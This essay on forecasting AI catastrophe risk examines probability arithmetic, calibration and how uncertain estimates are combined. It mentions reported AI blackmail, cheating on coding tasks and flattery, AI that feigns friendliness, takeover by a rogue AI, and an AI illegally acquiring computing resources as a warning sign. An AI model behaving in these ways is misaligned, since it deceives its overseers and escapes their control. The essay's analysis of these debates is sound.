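Soares accepts that we can't multiply the probabilities of handling each problem as if they were independent, because a society that handles one problem well will probably handle others well too. Suppose survival requires clearing ten hurdles, and there is a 10% chance that humanity is competent. A competent humanity has a 95% chance of clearing each hurdle, and an incompetent one has a 40% chance. The overall chance of survival is then about 6%. Treating the hurdles as independent, with the same average chance of clearing each, would give 0.04%. Adding hurdles that only an incompetent humanity would face hardly changes the 6%, because almost all of it comes from the case where humanity is competent.

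Soares says his argument could be wrong mainly if humanity soon becomes much more competent about AI than it seems to be about everything else. He considers this unlikely, citing the US government's early response to COVID-19. One reader pointed out that his list leaves out a major assumption, that an early rogue AI would defeat us. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that humans are bad enough at science and mathematics for AI to far surpass them.

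These arguments give little weight to how AI systems behave now. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize and so have an interest in the answer, criticise Yudkowsky and Soares for this. Yudkowsky and Soares cite incidents of blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and flattery as signs that AI systems have alien motives, but Barnett and colleagues reply that these are familiar human failings. They also object that if friendly behaviour counts for nothing because an AI may be playing a role, no behaviour could count against the theory. When a colleague brings homemade biscuits to the office, we don't seriously consider that they might be poisoned unless we have a specific reason to.

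Barnett and colleagues don't give a probability, but they are optimistic because they think developers will be able to correct problems as AI becomes more powerful. They compare future AI systems to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world. If AI stays at that stage long enough, they argue, people can find and fix its faults, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. To support this, they need evidence that the dangerous faults will appear while people can still fix them. Harms thinks that current systems look friendly only because they are too weak to do real harm. If he is right, good behaviour now is poor evidence about later systems, but he then needs other evidence for his pessimism.

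The pessimists' forecasting record is another reason for caution. Garfinkel notes that in 1999 Yudkowsky, then about 20, expected nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would probably lead to human extinction. In 2001, Yudkowsky expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel says he deliberately chose bad predictions, so they don't show how often Yudkowsky was wrong. He also reports that Yudkowsky put the risk from AI at around 50% in the early 2010s. A coherent forecaster can move from 50% to nearly 100%, but should expect to do so at most about half the time.

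Harms says that the authors are pessimistic because they spent years looking for solutions and found none, and that nobody should become as pessimistic from reading one short book. This is a reasonable defence of the authors having a different credence from their readers, but it also means that readers can't check much of the evidence behind that credence.

### The case for being confident of safety

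Bentham's Bulldog gets his 2.6% by multiplying five probabilities. He gives a 90% chance that people will eventually build superintelligent agents, a 30% chance that ordinary training will fail to align them, and a 30% chance that more sophisticated methods will fail too. He then gives a 40% chance that no alarming near miss will lead people to shut the systems down, and an 80% chance that the AI will be able to kill or disempower everyone:

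0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.026.

Harms accuses him of the "multiple-stage fallacy", Yudkowsky's name for errors that make an event look unlikely when people split it into steps. People don't raise the probabilities of later steps enough after supposing that the earlier ones happened. They forget other ways of reaching the same result. They also tend to give every step a moderate probability, and the product of enough moderate probabilities is small.

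Bentham's Bulldog replies that he did condition on the earlier steps, and that people also make the opposite error of forgetting to multiply. But his result depends heavily on how much he adjusted the later probabilities. If both ordinary training and more sophisticated methods have failed, alignment is probably harder than he expected, and the people responsible may be less competent. Raising the last four probabilities to 50%, 50%, 60% and 90% makes the result 12%, nearly five times higher, although no single probability rises by more than 20 points.

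Splitting up the problem can also exaggerate the danger. Harms imagines someone who knows little about any particular year and gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving AI in each one, which comes to a 63% chance of extinction over a century. The choice of steps matters too. Someone who gives 50% to each of five steps needed for disaster gets a 3% risk, while someone who gives 50% to each of five steps needed for survival gets 97%. Each may have thought they were being modest. To choose between these lists, we need to know which steps are necessary and how the outcome of one affects the next.

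The superforecasters' median of 0.38% and Bentham's Bulldog's 2.6% are also confident forecasts, in this case that catastrophe won't happen. If the field is too unsettled for anyone to be over 90% confident of catastrophe, it is also too unsettled for forecasts this low. Their defenders need either a good argument that catastrophe is unlikely or a reason to start from a low base rate.

### Many low-risk worlds and a few high-risk ones

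An entry in a 2022 essay contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable foundation, argued that people had overestimated the risk because they ignored their uncertainty about each step. The author asked 42 people, mostly online forum readers interested in AI risk, to estimate the probability of each step in a model Carlsmith published in 2021. A computer then picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used the same method in 2018 to study why we see no signs of alien civilisations.

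The risk was below 3% in slightly more than half of the 5,000 simulated worlds, and 50% or more in about 5% of them. The results skew low because the risk is a product of probabilities, so one low probability can reduce it sharply and a high one can't raise it back. For example, four steps at 60% each give 13%. A fifth step at 10% reduces the total to 1.3%, and a sixth at 100% leaves it at 1.3%.

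So a forecaster may give a middling probability while thinking that the risk is probably very low. The arithmetic mean of the simulated risks was about 9.6%. With that average, the q/r limit means that at most 19% of worlds could have a risk of 50% or more. In the simulation, 5% did.

The essay's headline estimate, however, was 1.6%, which comes from converting each probability to odds, taking the geometric mean, and converting the result back to a probability. But for deciding what to do, we need the arithmetic mean. Suppose a risk is equally likely to be 1% or 50%. In 200 such cases, we should expect one disaster among the 100 low-risk cases and 50 among the 100 high-risk cases, or 51 in total, which is 25.5%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 9.1%. An insurer who charged £9.10 for £100 of cover on each of the 200 cases would expect to take in £1,820 and pay out £5,100.

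A critic illustrated this objection with two coins, one that lands heads 99% of the time and one that does so 1% of the time. If a fair coin decides which one you toss, your probability of heads should be 50%. The geometric mean of the two probabilities is only about 10%, and the same method gives about 10% for tails. The author answered that he had used odds, which give 50% here. But odds solve the problem only because 99% and 1% are symmetrical around 50%, and they don't help if the two chances of heads are 1% and 50%.

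The geometric mean is easier to defend when several people forecast the same question, because it has done well in some large tests of how to combine opinions. As the example of the two mechanics showed, an average of calibrated forecasts can be underconfident. But the simulated worlds were supposed to be different ways things might really be, so the overall probability of a catastrophe is the weighted arithmetic mean of its probabilities in those worlds. The author said that either average was defensible and that the spread mattered more than any single number.

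Averaging different people's answers at each step creates another problem. Suppose one person gives 10% at each of six steps and another gives 99%. Their overall estimates are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If we average their answers at each step first, we get 54.5% six times, and the product is only 2.6%. This method treats the two people as if they were separately right or wrong at each step, when one of them may just understand AI better in general.

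In response, the author multiplied each respondent's own answers together, which raised the arithmetic mean from 9.6% to 17.3%. The essay's 1.6% and this 17.3% come from the same survey, so they differ because the answers were combined differently. The spread of answers also doesn't show how far the risk itself could vary, because people may disagree even when they have the same evidence.

### Is there a usable probability at all?

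Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore all these numbers. They say that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past cases, a reliable theory, or a record of good judgment, and that none of these is available for extinction caused by AI.

People have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as precedents for AI risk. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't infer from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They contrast AI risk with asteroid risk. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, know how frequency changes with size, and can estimate how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. For AI, we would also need to predict technology and politics, and no comparable theory exists.

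A good record on other questions doesn't help much either, because exaggerating very small risks barely worsens a forecaster's score. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine events whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. One forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same except that she never goes below 1%. To be 95% sure that the better forecaster would score higher, we would need about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and about a trillion under the Brier score. An ordinary track record therefore can't show whether 1% or one in a million is nearer the truth for a rare catastrophe.

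Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the published estimates are probably too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to join the field or take up forecasting. They leave aside possible biases in the other direction because they think the burden of proof is on people who want to restrict AI. That may be a fair rule for legislation, but it is a poor way to form a credence, for the reason Ngo gave. A reader objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their own claim that restricting AI would probably increase it.

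According to a more technical argument from 2026, even a perfect reasoner would not have a single right answer. In this argument, a probability is *canonical* if all reasonable scientific theories lead to about the same number given the evidence. The probability of an asteroid impact is canonical because everyone accepts the same physics and new observations narrow the answer. But theories of AI catastrophe, the argument goes, may differ completely about the future and still fit everything that has happened so far, so new evidence does little to decide between them.

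Suppose one theory puts the risk at 80% and another at 2%. Someone who gives the first theory a 90% chance of being right estimates the risk at 72%, while someone who gives it 10% estimates 10%. If new evidence doubles the odds in favour of the first theory, their estimates rise only to 76% and 16%. They may also disagree about what the evidence shows. Harms, for instance, interprets the friendliness of current AI models very differently from Barnett and colleagues.

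Critics replied that people on a planet that had never been hit by a meteor could still work out what one would do, and that everyday facts about algorithms, economics and politics contain far more information about AI than people have used. The author answered that the meteor case starts with an agreed mechanism, whereas the mechanism is disputed for AI. Unlimited computing power can't supply evidence that nobody has. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't show that the existing evidence favours neither theory. People may just not have worked out what each theory predicts.

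According to the 2026 argument, the probability also depends on how we describe the event. Many definitions of existential catastrophe include the permanent loss of humanity's potential. To check that a loss is permanent, we would have to know that recovery never happens, and no simulation that stops after a finite time can settle this in every case. People who use different tests for permanent loss will calculate the probabilities of different sets of futures.

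Ordinary estimates already depend heavily on such choices. Alexander gives a 20% chance that the first AIs powerful enough to eliminate humanity will want to do so, and a 30% chance that, if they don't, something else, such as a dictatorship, will permanently curtail humanity's potential. Taken literally, these figures give a 44% chance of one or the other, more than twice his 20% for "doom". Assumptions about how people will respond matter too. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that we can estimate the risk from an asteroid with or without an attempt to deflect it, but have no clear way to describe AI development without safety work, since companies also need their products to do what users want.

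These problems are much smaller for a narrower question, such as whether any humans will be alive in 2100. That question has a definite answer that doesn't depend on the infinite future, although it could still be hard to tell whether AI caused an extinction. The 2026 argument includes a proposal to look for warning signs that both sides agree on in advance. For example, if both agreed that an AI illegally acquiring $100 million of computing resources would make catastrophe more likely, they would both raise their estimates if it happened.

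### What each position assumes about the ideal credence

People who are confident of disaster must think that someone with their evidence and unlimited reasoning power would also be confident of it, and that their own reasoning is good enough to find this out. The same applies to people who are confident of safety.

A middling forecast is consistent with several views. The forecaster might think that perfect reasoning would also give a middling probability, because the evidence doesn't settle the question. Or she might think that perfect reasoning would give a probability near 0% or 100%, but not know which. In that case, a forecast of 20% still implies that she thinks the answer near 0% is much more likely than the one near 100%.

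Narayanan and Kapoor don't need to assume anything about the ideal credence. Even if it exists, they can say that nobody can show the public that their own estimate is close to it. If the 2026 argument is right, there is a range of ideal credences, one for each reasonable starting theory, and the gap between a forecast and the ideal credence isn't defined until someone chooses a theory.

The q/r limit applies to forecasters who believe there is a single ideal credence and expect it to match their own on average. Someone who forecasts 0.38% can assign at most a 0.42% chance to the ideal credence being 90% or higher. She can't consider such a high ideal credence reasonably likely without raising her own forecast. Someone who gives the same event 90% can assign at most about a 10% chance to the ideal credence being 0.38% or lower.

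## When does uncertainty become an excuse for a moderate number?

The q/r limit hardly constrains a forecaster who says 50%. She can defend her answer by saying that the truth may be extreme but she can't do better than the middle. That defense is consistent with whatever she learns later, and she can use it for any question, including an election, the outcome of AI, or whether 7614829 is prime, even if she hasn't tried dividing it by 3.

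A moderate number is also safe for the forecaster. On a single yes-or-no question, 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens, while 90% gets either 0.01 or 0.81, so saying 50% avoids the risk of a very bad score. The number doesn't show how much work went into it. A customer who hears 32% from a mechanic can't tell from the number alone whether the pump has no label, which makes 32% her best achievable forecast, or whether she hasn't bothered to turn the pump over and read the label.

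Moving every forecast toward 50% makes small risks look too large and large risks too small, so it isn't a cautious compromise. Suppose a forecaster moves every probability halfway to 50%, so that 2% becomes 26% and 90% becomes 70%, and each event would cost her £100,000. She would pay £20,000 to prevent the first event, although this saves her only £2,000 on average, and refuse to pay £80,000 to prevent the second, although this would save her £90,000.

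### From "we cannot know" to "it will be fine"

Uncertainty can also be an excuse for a low number. In Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI. He argues that nobody foresaw the effects of printing or fossil fuels at the start, and that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of AI. He also thinks that people who keep arguing about the distant future talk themselves into pessimism, because it is easier to describe how a society is destroyed than how it holds together. He concludes that every specific scenario is unlikely, and that extinction is one distant possibility among many.

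Cowen still wants people to work on AI safety, and he has funded some of that work. Part of his case for going ahead doesn't depend on agnosticism. Most living Americans have known only American dominance and slow technological change, and he thinks that period is ending anyway, so nobody can choose to stand still. He also thinks AI could bring immense benefits and help with other existential risks, and he sees no prospect of an international agreement to slow it down.

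Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is concluding from "we have no idea what will happen" that "it will be fine". He imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship 100 miles long on its way to Earth. People would have no idea what it was going to do, and that uncertainty wouldn't reassure them.

Alexander looks for a missing premise that would rescue the argument. The first is a low base rate, since humanity has survived perhaps a hundred major inventions. But he can just as easily get a base rate of nearly 100% by counting the times a more intelligent species of early human replaced its predecessor. The second is that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes, and so has a 1% chance. The starship's crew might be missionaries, scientists or uranium buyers, but listing more possibilities doesn't make the ship safer.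 The third is that a danger counts as zero until someone proves it. Alexander compares this with early statements that there was "no evidence" of the new coronavirus spreading between people, made before anyone had studied whether it did.

The objection to counting scenarios seems decisive. If there are 100 equally likely scenarios and 30 of them end in extinction, each scenario is unlikely, but extinction still has a 30% chance. Cowen's remark that destruction is easy to imagine is a reason to suspect that people list too many bad scenarios, but it doesn't supply a number. He also expects AI to do considerably more good than harm, which is itself a forecast about the long run. The objection doesn't undermine his claim that standing still is impossible, because that claim compares the available choices, although a high enough risk would change the comparison.

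Alexander then offers his own rule for total ignorance. The answer to "are bloxors greeblic?" should be 50%, and anyone who gives a different number needs a specific argument for it. At the time, he gave a 33% chance of AI causing human extinction, so under his rule he needed such an argument too. The rule also gives a moderate number based on ignorance alone, which is the practice in dispute.

### A respectable probability for an unsupported claim

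In December 2025 David Thorstad criticised what he calls the "nontrivial probability gambit". People use it to defend longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh very heavily in decisions today. Some arguments for longtermism rely on the "time of perils" hypothesis. In the strong version Thorstad considers, the risk of existential catastrophe is 10–20% this century, falls by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000 within a few centuries, and stays that low for a million years or more. When critics say the evidence for this is weak, defenders reply that even a 1% chance that the hypothesis is true would make reducing the risk enormously valuable. Thorstad objects that they have supplied a number without adding any evidence.

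He says anyone can use uncertainty to justify a moderate probability for almost any hypothesis. His example is the hypothesis that all future people will be captives forced to listen to Christmas carols forever, to which he would readily give a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. No more than 100 mutually incompatible hypotheses can each have a 1% chance, and people can invent far more than 100. Even if each claim in an argument gets a 1% chance, an argument that needs three independent claims has only a one in a million chance that all three are true.

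One of the philosophers Thorstad criticised replied that the 1% only illustrated his point about averaging over several models of the future. Thorstad had concluded in an earlier paper that the hypothesis was probably false, but a claim can be probably false and still have a 10% chance of being true. If the stakes are high enough, they matter unless the probability is negligible. The philosopher added that people disagree about which claims are implausible at the outset, so neither side can treat its own starting point as the default. Another reader thought the carols were a poor comparison because that hypothesis is much more specific and hardly anyone would work to bring it about, whereas people in every generation will want to avoid dying in a catastrophe.

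The hypothesis has four parts: the present risk, the early fall, the size of the fall and the long safe period. If each has a 30% chance given the ones before it, the whole hypothesis has a 0.8% chance. At 5% each, the chance is about six in a million. To get down to 10⁻¹⁵, the four probabilities would have to average about 0.02%, or odds of more than 5,000 to 1 against each part even if the earlier ones are true. So Thorstad is right that 1% isn't a neutral starting point, but a negligible probability also needs an argument.

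### Does self-doubt mean spreading probabilities evenly?

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated when AI would become transformative, partly by comparing the computation AI needs with the computation brains and evolution have used. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives her results as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejected the method and expected AI sooner. In the imaginary dialogue that makes up much of his essay, a character called Humbali argues for moderation on behalf of people Yudkowsky had met. Yudkowsky says that Open Philanthropy didn't argue this way.

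Humbali first defends an older forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated the brain's computing power and predicted human-level AI for around 2010, when supercomputers would match it. Humbali calls this a base rate and says that anyone unsure of their own model should move towards it. Yudkowsky answers that a base rate has to come from things similar enough to the thing being forecast. The brain also runs on about 20 watts, and nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply 20 watts. He thinks AI will differ from the brain as much in how it uses computation as in how it uses energy.

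Later Humbali asks, "what if you're wrong?" Yudkowsky's probabilities are concentrated in fewer years than Open Philanthropy's, so they have lower *entropy*, a measure of how widely someone has spread their probabilities:

H = Σ pᵢ ln(1/pᵢ).

For a fixed list of outcomes, entropy is highest when every outcome has the same probability. Humbali concludes that someone who might be wrong should move towards higher entropy, and therefore later dates.

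Yudkowsky replies with a forecast that has far higher entropy than either of theirs. Humans have gone at least 50,000 years without building artificial general intelligence, so suppose someone expects it to take about 50,000 more. If the chance is the same every year, that forecast gives only a 1.4% probability of success in the next thousand years. Humbali has to admit that anyone who said this would sound overconfident. He then claims that a median of about 30 years is as uncertain as anyone can be, since someone with a later median thinks AI probably won't arrive within 30 years and someone with an earlier one thinks it probably will. But the same argument works for any date he picks, since someone with a median of 50 years is perfectly undecided about whether AI will arrive within 50 years.

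The result of spreading probability evenly depends on how the outcomes are divided. If the possible outcomes of AI are catastrophe and no catastrophe, an even split gives catastrophe 50%. If they are catastrophe, stagnation and prosperity, it gives 33%. Dividing prosperity into four kinds lowers the probability of catastrophe to 17%, even though there is no new evidence.

Dates have the same problem. One person might give every year the same probability, while another might give the same probability to every doubling of the waiting time, which is uniform over its logarithm. The table compares their probabilities for an event that both are sure will happen at least one year from now and before some latest date.

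| Latest date considered | Median, even over years | Median, even over logarithms | Chance within 10 years, even over years | Chance within 10 years, even over logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | About 50 years | 10 years | 9% | 50% |
| 1,000 years | About 500 years | About 32 years | 0.9% | 33% |
| 10,000 years | About 5,000 years | 100 years | 0.09% | 25% |

Both people can say they have assumed nothing. Without a latest date, no distribution over years has the highest entropy, because someone can always spread the probability over more years.

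One reader of the dialogue offered a better version of Humbali's idea, in which entropy is measured against a background distribution m:

Hₘ = −Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/mᵢ).

Entropy relative to a background distribution m is highest when the forecast p equals m, so maximizing it means departing from the background only as far as the facts require. For coins and shuffled cards, symmetry supplies the background, because relabelling the faces or the cards changes nothing that matters. For another event, a long record of similar cases might give a background probability of 10%. A forecast of 50% is then 0.51 nats from the background and a forecast of 1% only 0.07, so 50% is much bolder. This agrees with measuring confidence by distance from a known base rate. It doesn't justify Humbali's position, because he uses his own forecast, and those of the people he respects, as the background for everyone else. That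 background may be good, but he has to argue for it.

Doubt can even make a forecast more confident. Another reader gave roughly this example. Someone thinks she saw a dropped phone fall upwards, and becomes much less sure about gravity. When she considers that she may have misread what she saw, she should go back to being nearly certain that phones fall down. Yudkowsky looks for the direction of his errors, and moves his AI forecasts somewhat later because events have tended to take longer than he expected. This doesn't show that his early dates are right, which would require separate evidence.

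Sometimes symmetry justifies 50%. A forum post about the philosopher Adam Elga's views, *subjective probabilities should be sharp*, gives the example of whether the number of people born in 1984 was even. We have almost no relevant evidence, but we also have no reason to favor even over odd. Elga contrasts this with a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Nothing in that evidence points to a particular probability that the next object will be toothpaste. Many philosophers would give a range, such as 10% to 80%. Elga himself thinks credences should be precise, but a range at least distinguishes the jellyfish case from the births case.

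### People who say 50% and mean "no idea"

When surveys asked for the probability of fairly unlikely events, such as dying of breast cancer, suspiciously many people answered 50. *Fifty-fifty=50%?* (Fischhoff and De Bruin, 1999) reports two studies of this "blip". It appeared when people could write any number, but disappeared when they chose from a scale with printed options. The researchers concluded that some people had written 50 to express the phrase "fifty-fifty", meaning that they had no idea.

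A few people who say 50% because they have no idea can distort an average badly. Suppose 900 people put a risk at 5% and 100 people with no idea say 50%. The average is 9.5%, nearly double the informed estimate. If the 900 instead say 95%, the same 100 people pull the average down to 90.5%.

*What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?* (Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues, 2002) examines how analysts could redistribute the excess 50s among other answers. But deleting or moving the 50s can't remove all the guesses, because a person with no idea can also write 20%, which will look more considered. *What can we learn from the fifties?* finds that at least 30% of the answers it identifies as uninformative were numbers other than 50.

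The wording of a question or forecast also matters. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, gave 1,202 people probabilities in words, numbers or both. The blip at 50 was smaller when the format included numbers. Vague wording seems to lead to vague answers, which is a reason to ask for numbers even when people doubt them.

### A forecast at odds with its own calculation

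A computer model can also produce an unjustified moderate number, and its written reasoning sometimes shows where the number went wrong. *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* (Schwarz, 2026) describes a case from the BTF-2 tests. In October 2025, the agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 had to forecast whether more than 1.3 million people would vote in New York's mayoral election. It found that 1.1 million people had voted in the primary and that turnout in the general election had historically been 1.22 times as high, which gives 1.34 million, just above the threshold. The agent called the ratio "unstable across cycles" and forecast a 25% chance, but more than two million people voted.

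The agent was right to distrust the ratio, since the actual ratio was at least 1.8. But that distrust should have led it to widen the range around 1.34 million. With a typical error of 200,000 votes, the chance of passing 1.3 million is 58%, and with an error of 400,000 it is 54%. As long as errors in either direction are equally likely, widening the range can't bring the forecast below 50%. To get to 25%, the agent needed a reason to expect fewer votes than it had calculated, or a low fallback probability in case the calculation was unsound. Even with a fallback of zero, it would have needed to believe that the 58% calculation had at most a 43% chance of being sound.

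Schwarz suggests that training against overconfidence may make models unwilling to state conclusions they have good reason to hold. He also mentions the forecasters' adage that "things don't happen", which would explain why the agent ended up on the "no" side of 50%. Some of his other examples fit that adage better than they fit moderation, because the agent was confident that something wouldn't happen and was wrong. It described how the UN Security Council might adopt a ceasefire resolution without an American veto and gave this an 8% chance. The Council adopted one that way in November. The agent also gave a 10% chance to direct contact between the American and Venezuelan governments, and President Trump later called President Maduro.

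The cases come from an audit in which human forecasters examined 130 of the agent's worst forecasts. Such an audit is useful for finding faults but is a poor way to estimate how common they are, because it leaves out cases where the agent talked itself out of a wrong conclusion. Schwarz himself calls his examples rare.

### Can the forecaster say what is missing?

We can't tell from the number alone whether it is an excuse, so we have to ask the forecaster to explain it. A mechanic who says 50% for a rattling pump can explain that she can't see which seal it has, and that finding out is equally likely to move her forecast to 95% or to 5%.

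Asking a forecaster what would change her mind often shows when her uncertainty is an excuse. If she can't name anything, she may not have looked. If everything she can name would move her forecast upwards, she should move it up now. Yudkowsky says he has often learned about a subject and then realised that almost any specific fact about it would have moved him in the same direction.

But someone can recite a list of unknowns without having thought about any of them. On a one-off question, only one of the possible findings turns up, so nobody learns how the forecaster would have reacted to the others. An honest forecaster can also fail the test. Ngo wants people to allow for flaws they can't identify, so they can't say how finding one would change their forecast.

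### Do the revisions add up?

A forecaster's past revisions provide a check that doesn't rely on her explanations. If she is coherent, the squared changes in her probability q add up, on average, to the fall in q(1 − q), which measures her uncertainty. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turn this equality into a test that works even when nobody knows what the right forecasts were. In their example, Abigail's probability of a Republican victory goes from 35% to 54%, then to 78%, then down to 44%. Her squared changes add up to 0.209, but q(1 − q) has risen slightly, from 0.228 to 0.246, so she has changed her mind a lot without becoming more certain. That can happen to anyone once, but if it happens on question after question, she is moving too much.

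Unwarranted moderation has the opposite effect. Suppose someone says 70% for events that happen 90% of the time. When the answers come in, her average squared movement is 0.9 × 0.3² + 0.1 × 0.7² = 0.13, but her uncertainty falls by 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. She moves too little for the certainty she gains because the outcomes surprise her less often than her 70% implied.

The test can't detect unjustified forecasts of 50%, which is where it is most needed. A change of any size d from 50% reduces q(1 − q) by exactly d², so the two sides always match. Someone who says 50% about everything until the answers are announced therefore passes perfectly, even if the answers were easy to predict.

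The test also can't show that someone moved too little on a single question. Augenblick and Rabin imagine a politician who will win unless he makes a gaffe before election day. Suppose he has a 50% chance of winning with 100 days left. If he makes no gaffe, a perfect forecaster rises from 50% to 100% in tiny steps, and her total movement, the sum of her squared changes, is only about 0.003. The average over all possible campaigns is 0.25, but half the time he makes no gaffe. Too much movement is easier to detect. A coherent forecaster who starts at 50% has less than a 5% chance of total movement above 2.69. For collections of forecasts, Augenblick and Rabin advise using their main test only when total movement across the collection is at least 3, which takes about 12 settled questions that start at 50%, or about 33 that start at 10%.

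They applied it to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, these people's forecasts moved 20% more than their gain in certainty justified. The forecasts could still have been too moderate, because too much movement and too much moderation can occur together. *Base-Rate Neglect* (Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin, 2019) studies people who give too little weight to what they already believed. They overreact to news, yet their beliefs are too moderate on average. Suppose someone is 90% sure of a claim, which is odds of 9 to 1, but mistakenly counts only the square root of those odds when she updates. After seeing evidence that should double her odds to 18 to 1, or 95%, she ends up less sure than she started, at 6 to 1, or 86%.

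The experiment and market data in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* show that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. A forecaster who does this could pass the test overall because her two errors cancel, but still be too timid whenever the evidence is strong.

### Does the number match a stated fallback?

A forecaster who cites doubts about her argument can say how large they are, and her number should then follow from the sound/flawed formula. Suppose the forecaster with an argument for 98% and a fallback of 30% announces 50%. The formula implies that she gives the argument only a 29% chance of being sound, which is far too low if arguments like hers are sound 80% of the time. No degree of doubt can explain an announcement of 25%, because the formula's result has to lie between 30% and 98%.

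A forecaster can also test her number by asking about the other possible outcomes. If she says 50% for catastrophe because she has no idea, she may say 50% for stagnation and 50% for prosperity for the same reason. These add up to 150%, but the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes can't total more than 100%. She can use this check on a one-off question without waiting for the outcome.

This check catches only numbers that are inconsistent with each other. A forecaster can still reach any number between 30% and 98% by going back and adjusting the fallback and the chance that the argument is sound. Stating both before doing the calculation makes that harder, as does using the same fallback for similar questions. Neither practice shows whether the fallback was right, and the fallback is most of what people disagree about when they forecast the long-run outcome of AI.

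### How did earlier middling forecasts turn out?

If a forecaster has said 50% a hundred times, about 50 of those events should have happened. This is a rough check, because luck alone could easily give anything from 40 to 60. A forecaster can also pass it without knowing anything. If someone tosses a coin to decide whether to ask "will it happen?" or "will it fail to happen?", about half the answers will be yes whatever happens, so a person who always says 50% will be calibrated.

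Sorting the forecasts by something she knew at the time reveals more. Suppose her notes leaned towards yes on 60 of the hundred questions and towards no on the other 40. If 45 of the 60 events happened and only 5 of the 40 did, she was perfectly calibrated at 50%, but she could have said 75% for the first group and 12.5% for the second, which would have lowered her Brier score from 0.25 to 0.156. The audit of Opus 4.6 looked for this kind of unused information by comparing the agent's reasoning with its final number, but only on forecasts that had already gone badly. Researchers would need to make the same comparison on all its forecasts to learn whether it should rely more on its calculations.

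A forecaster who says 50% about the long-run outcome of AI doesn't have a hundred similar questions to sort. Her record on elections and court cases could show whether she tends to underuse her evidence, but not how informative her evidence about AI is.

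## Does the gap change what one should do or say?

People often have to act on a middling forecast before anyone can tell whether a more confident one was available. Suppose the mechanic's customer can pay £30 for a valve that would prevent £100 of flood damage if the new pump fails. The mechanic forecasts a 32% chance of failure, so going without the valve would cost £32 on average, and the customer should buy it.

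She can't say whether the pump's chance of failing is 95% or 5%, but this doesn't affect the choice. Her forecast q is already the average of the possible chances p, so the expected loss is the same as if every pump had a 32% chance of failing:

E[100p] = 100 × E[p] = 100q.

Someone who must choose once, can't learn anything first, and wants the lowest expected loss should use the achievable forecast and ignore the gap.

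The gap matters more when one choice covers many pumps. Suppose a landlord buys ten from a crate in which either every seal is bad or every seal is sound. On average 3.2 will fail, the same as if each failed independently with a 32% chance. But the chance that at least nine fail is 27%, compared with about 1 in 4,000 if the failures were independent. A landlord who could pay for three floods but not for nine should therefore be willing to pay more for protection than if the failures were independent.

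### What is it worth to find out?

Now suppose the customer can read the label before deciding. There is a 30% chance that the seal is bad, in which case the customer buys the valve for £30. Otherwise the customer goes without and expects to lose £5. The expected cost is

0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 5 = 12.5.

Without the label it was £30, so reading the label is worth up to £17.50. If every pump had a 32% chance of failing, the label would be worth nothing because there would be nothing to learn from it. A customer who can't wait should make the same choice in both situations, but one who can wait should pay to find out more only in the first.

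For a valve that costs c, the value of learning the chance is

min(c, 100q) − E[min(c, 100p)].

| Price of valve | Best choice at 32% | Expected cost now | Expected cost after reading the label | Value of the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £3 | Buy | £3 | £3 | £0 |
| £10 | Buy | £10 | £6.50 | £3.50 |
| £30 | Buy | £30 | £12.50 | £17.50 |
| £60 | Go without | £32 | £21.50 | £10.50 |
| £96 | Go without | £32 | £32 | £0 |

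The gap is the same in every row, but the label can't change the decision when the valve is priced at £3 or £96, because a £3 valve is worth buying even for a sound pump and a £96 valve isn't worth buying even for a faulty one. Shaking the pump gives weaker evidence than the label, so it saves less, an average of £6.40 if done before deciding on the £30 valve.

Working out the answer before betting also has a value, which depends on the stake. If the friend with the licence plate bets £1 at 10 to 1, her 24% forecast gives her an expected profit of £1.64. If she first found out whether the number was prime, and bet only if it was, her expected profit would be £2.40. Half an hour of long division is therefore worth 76p to her, which hardly justifies the effort. With a stake of £1,000, it would be worth £760.

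The value of more work to a forecaster depends on how far it could move her forecast, which may be much less than the gap. On Kosoy's hard-core questions, a forecast of 50% is always 50 points from the ideal credence, but no feasible amount of work will improve it appreciably, so she has almost no reason to keep thinking.

### Saying how far the number might move

The less a credence is likely to move with further evidence or thought, the more *resilient* it is. Suppose you have seen one coin land heads in 50 of 100 tosses and have never seen a second coin tossed. If you initially thought every possible bias equally likely for each coin, you should give each a 50% chance of heads on its next toss. If both then land heads, your credence in heads on the following toss should rise to 50.5% for the first coin and 67% for the second.

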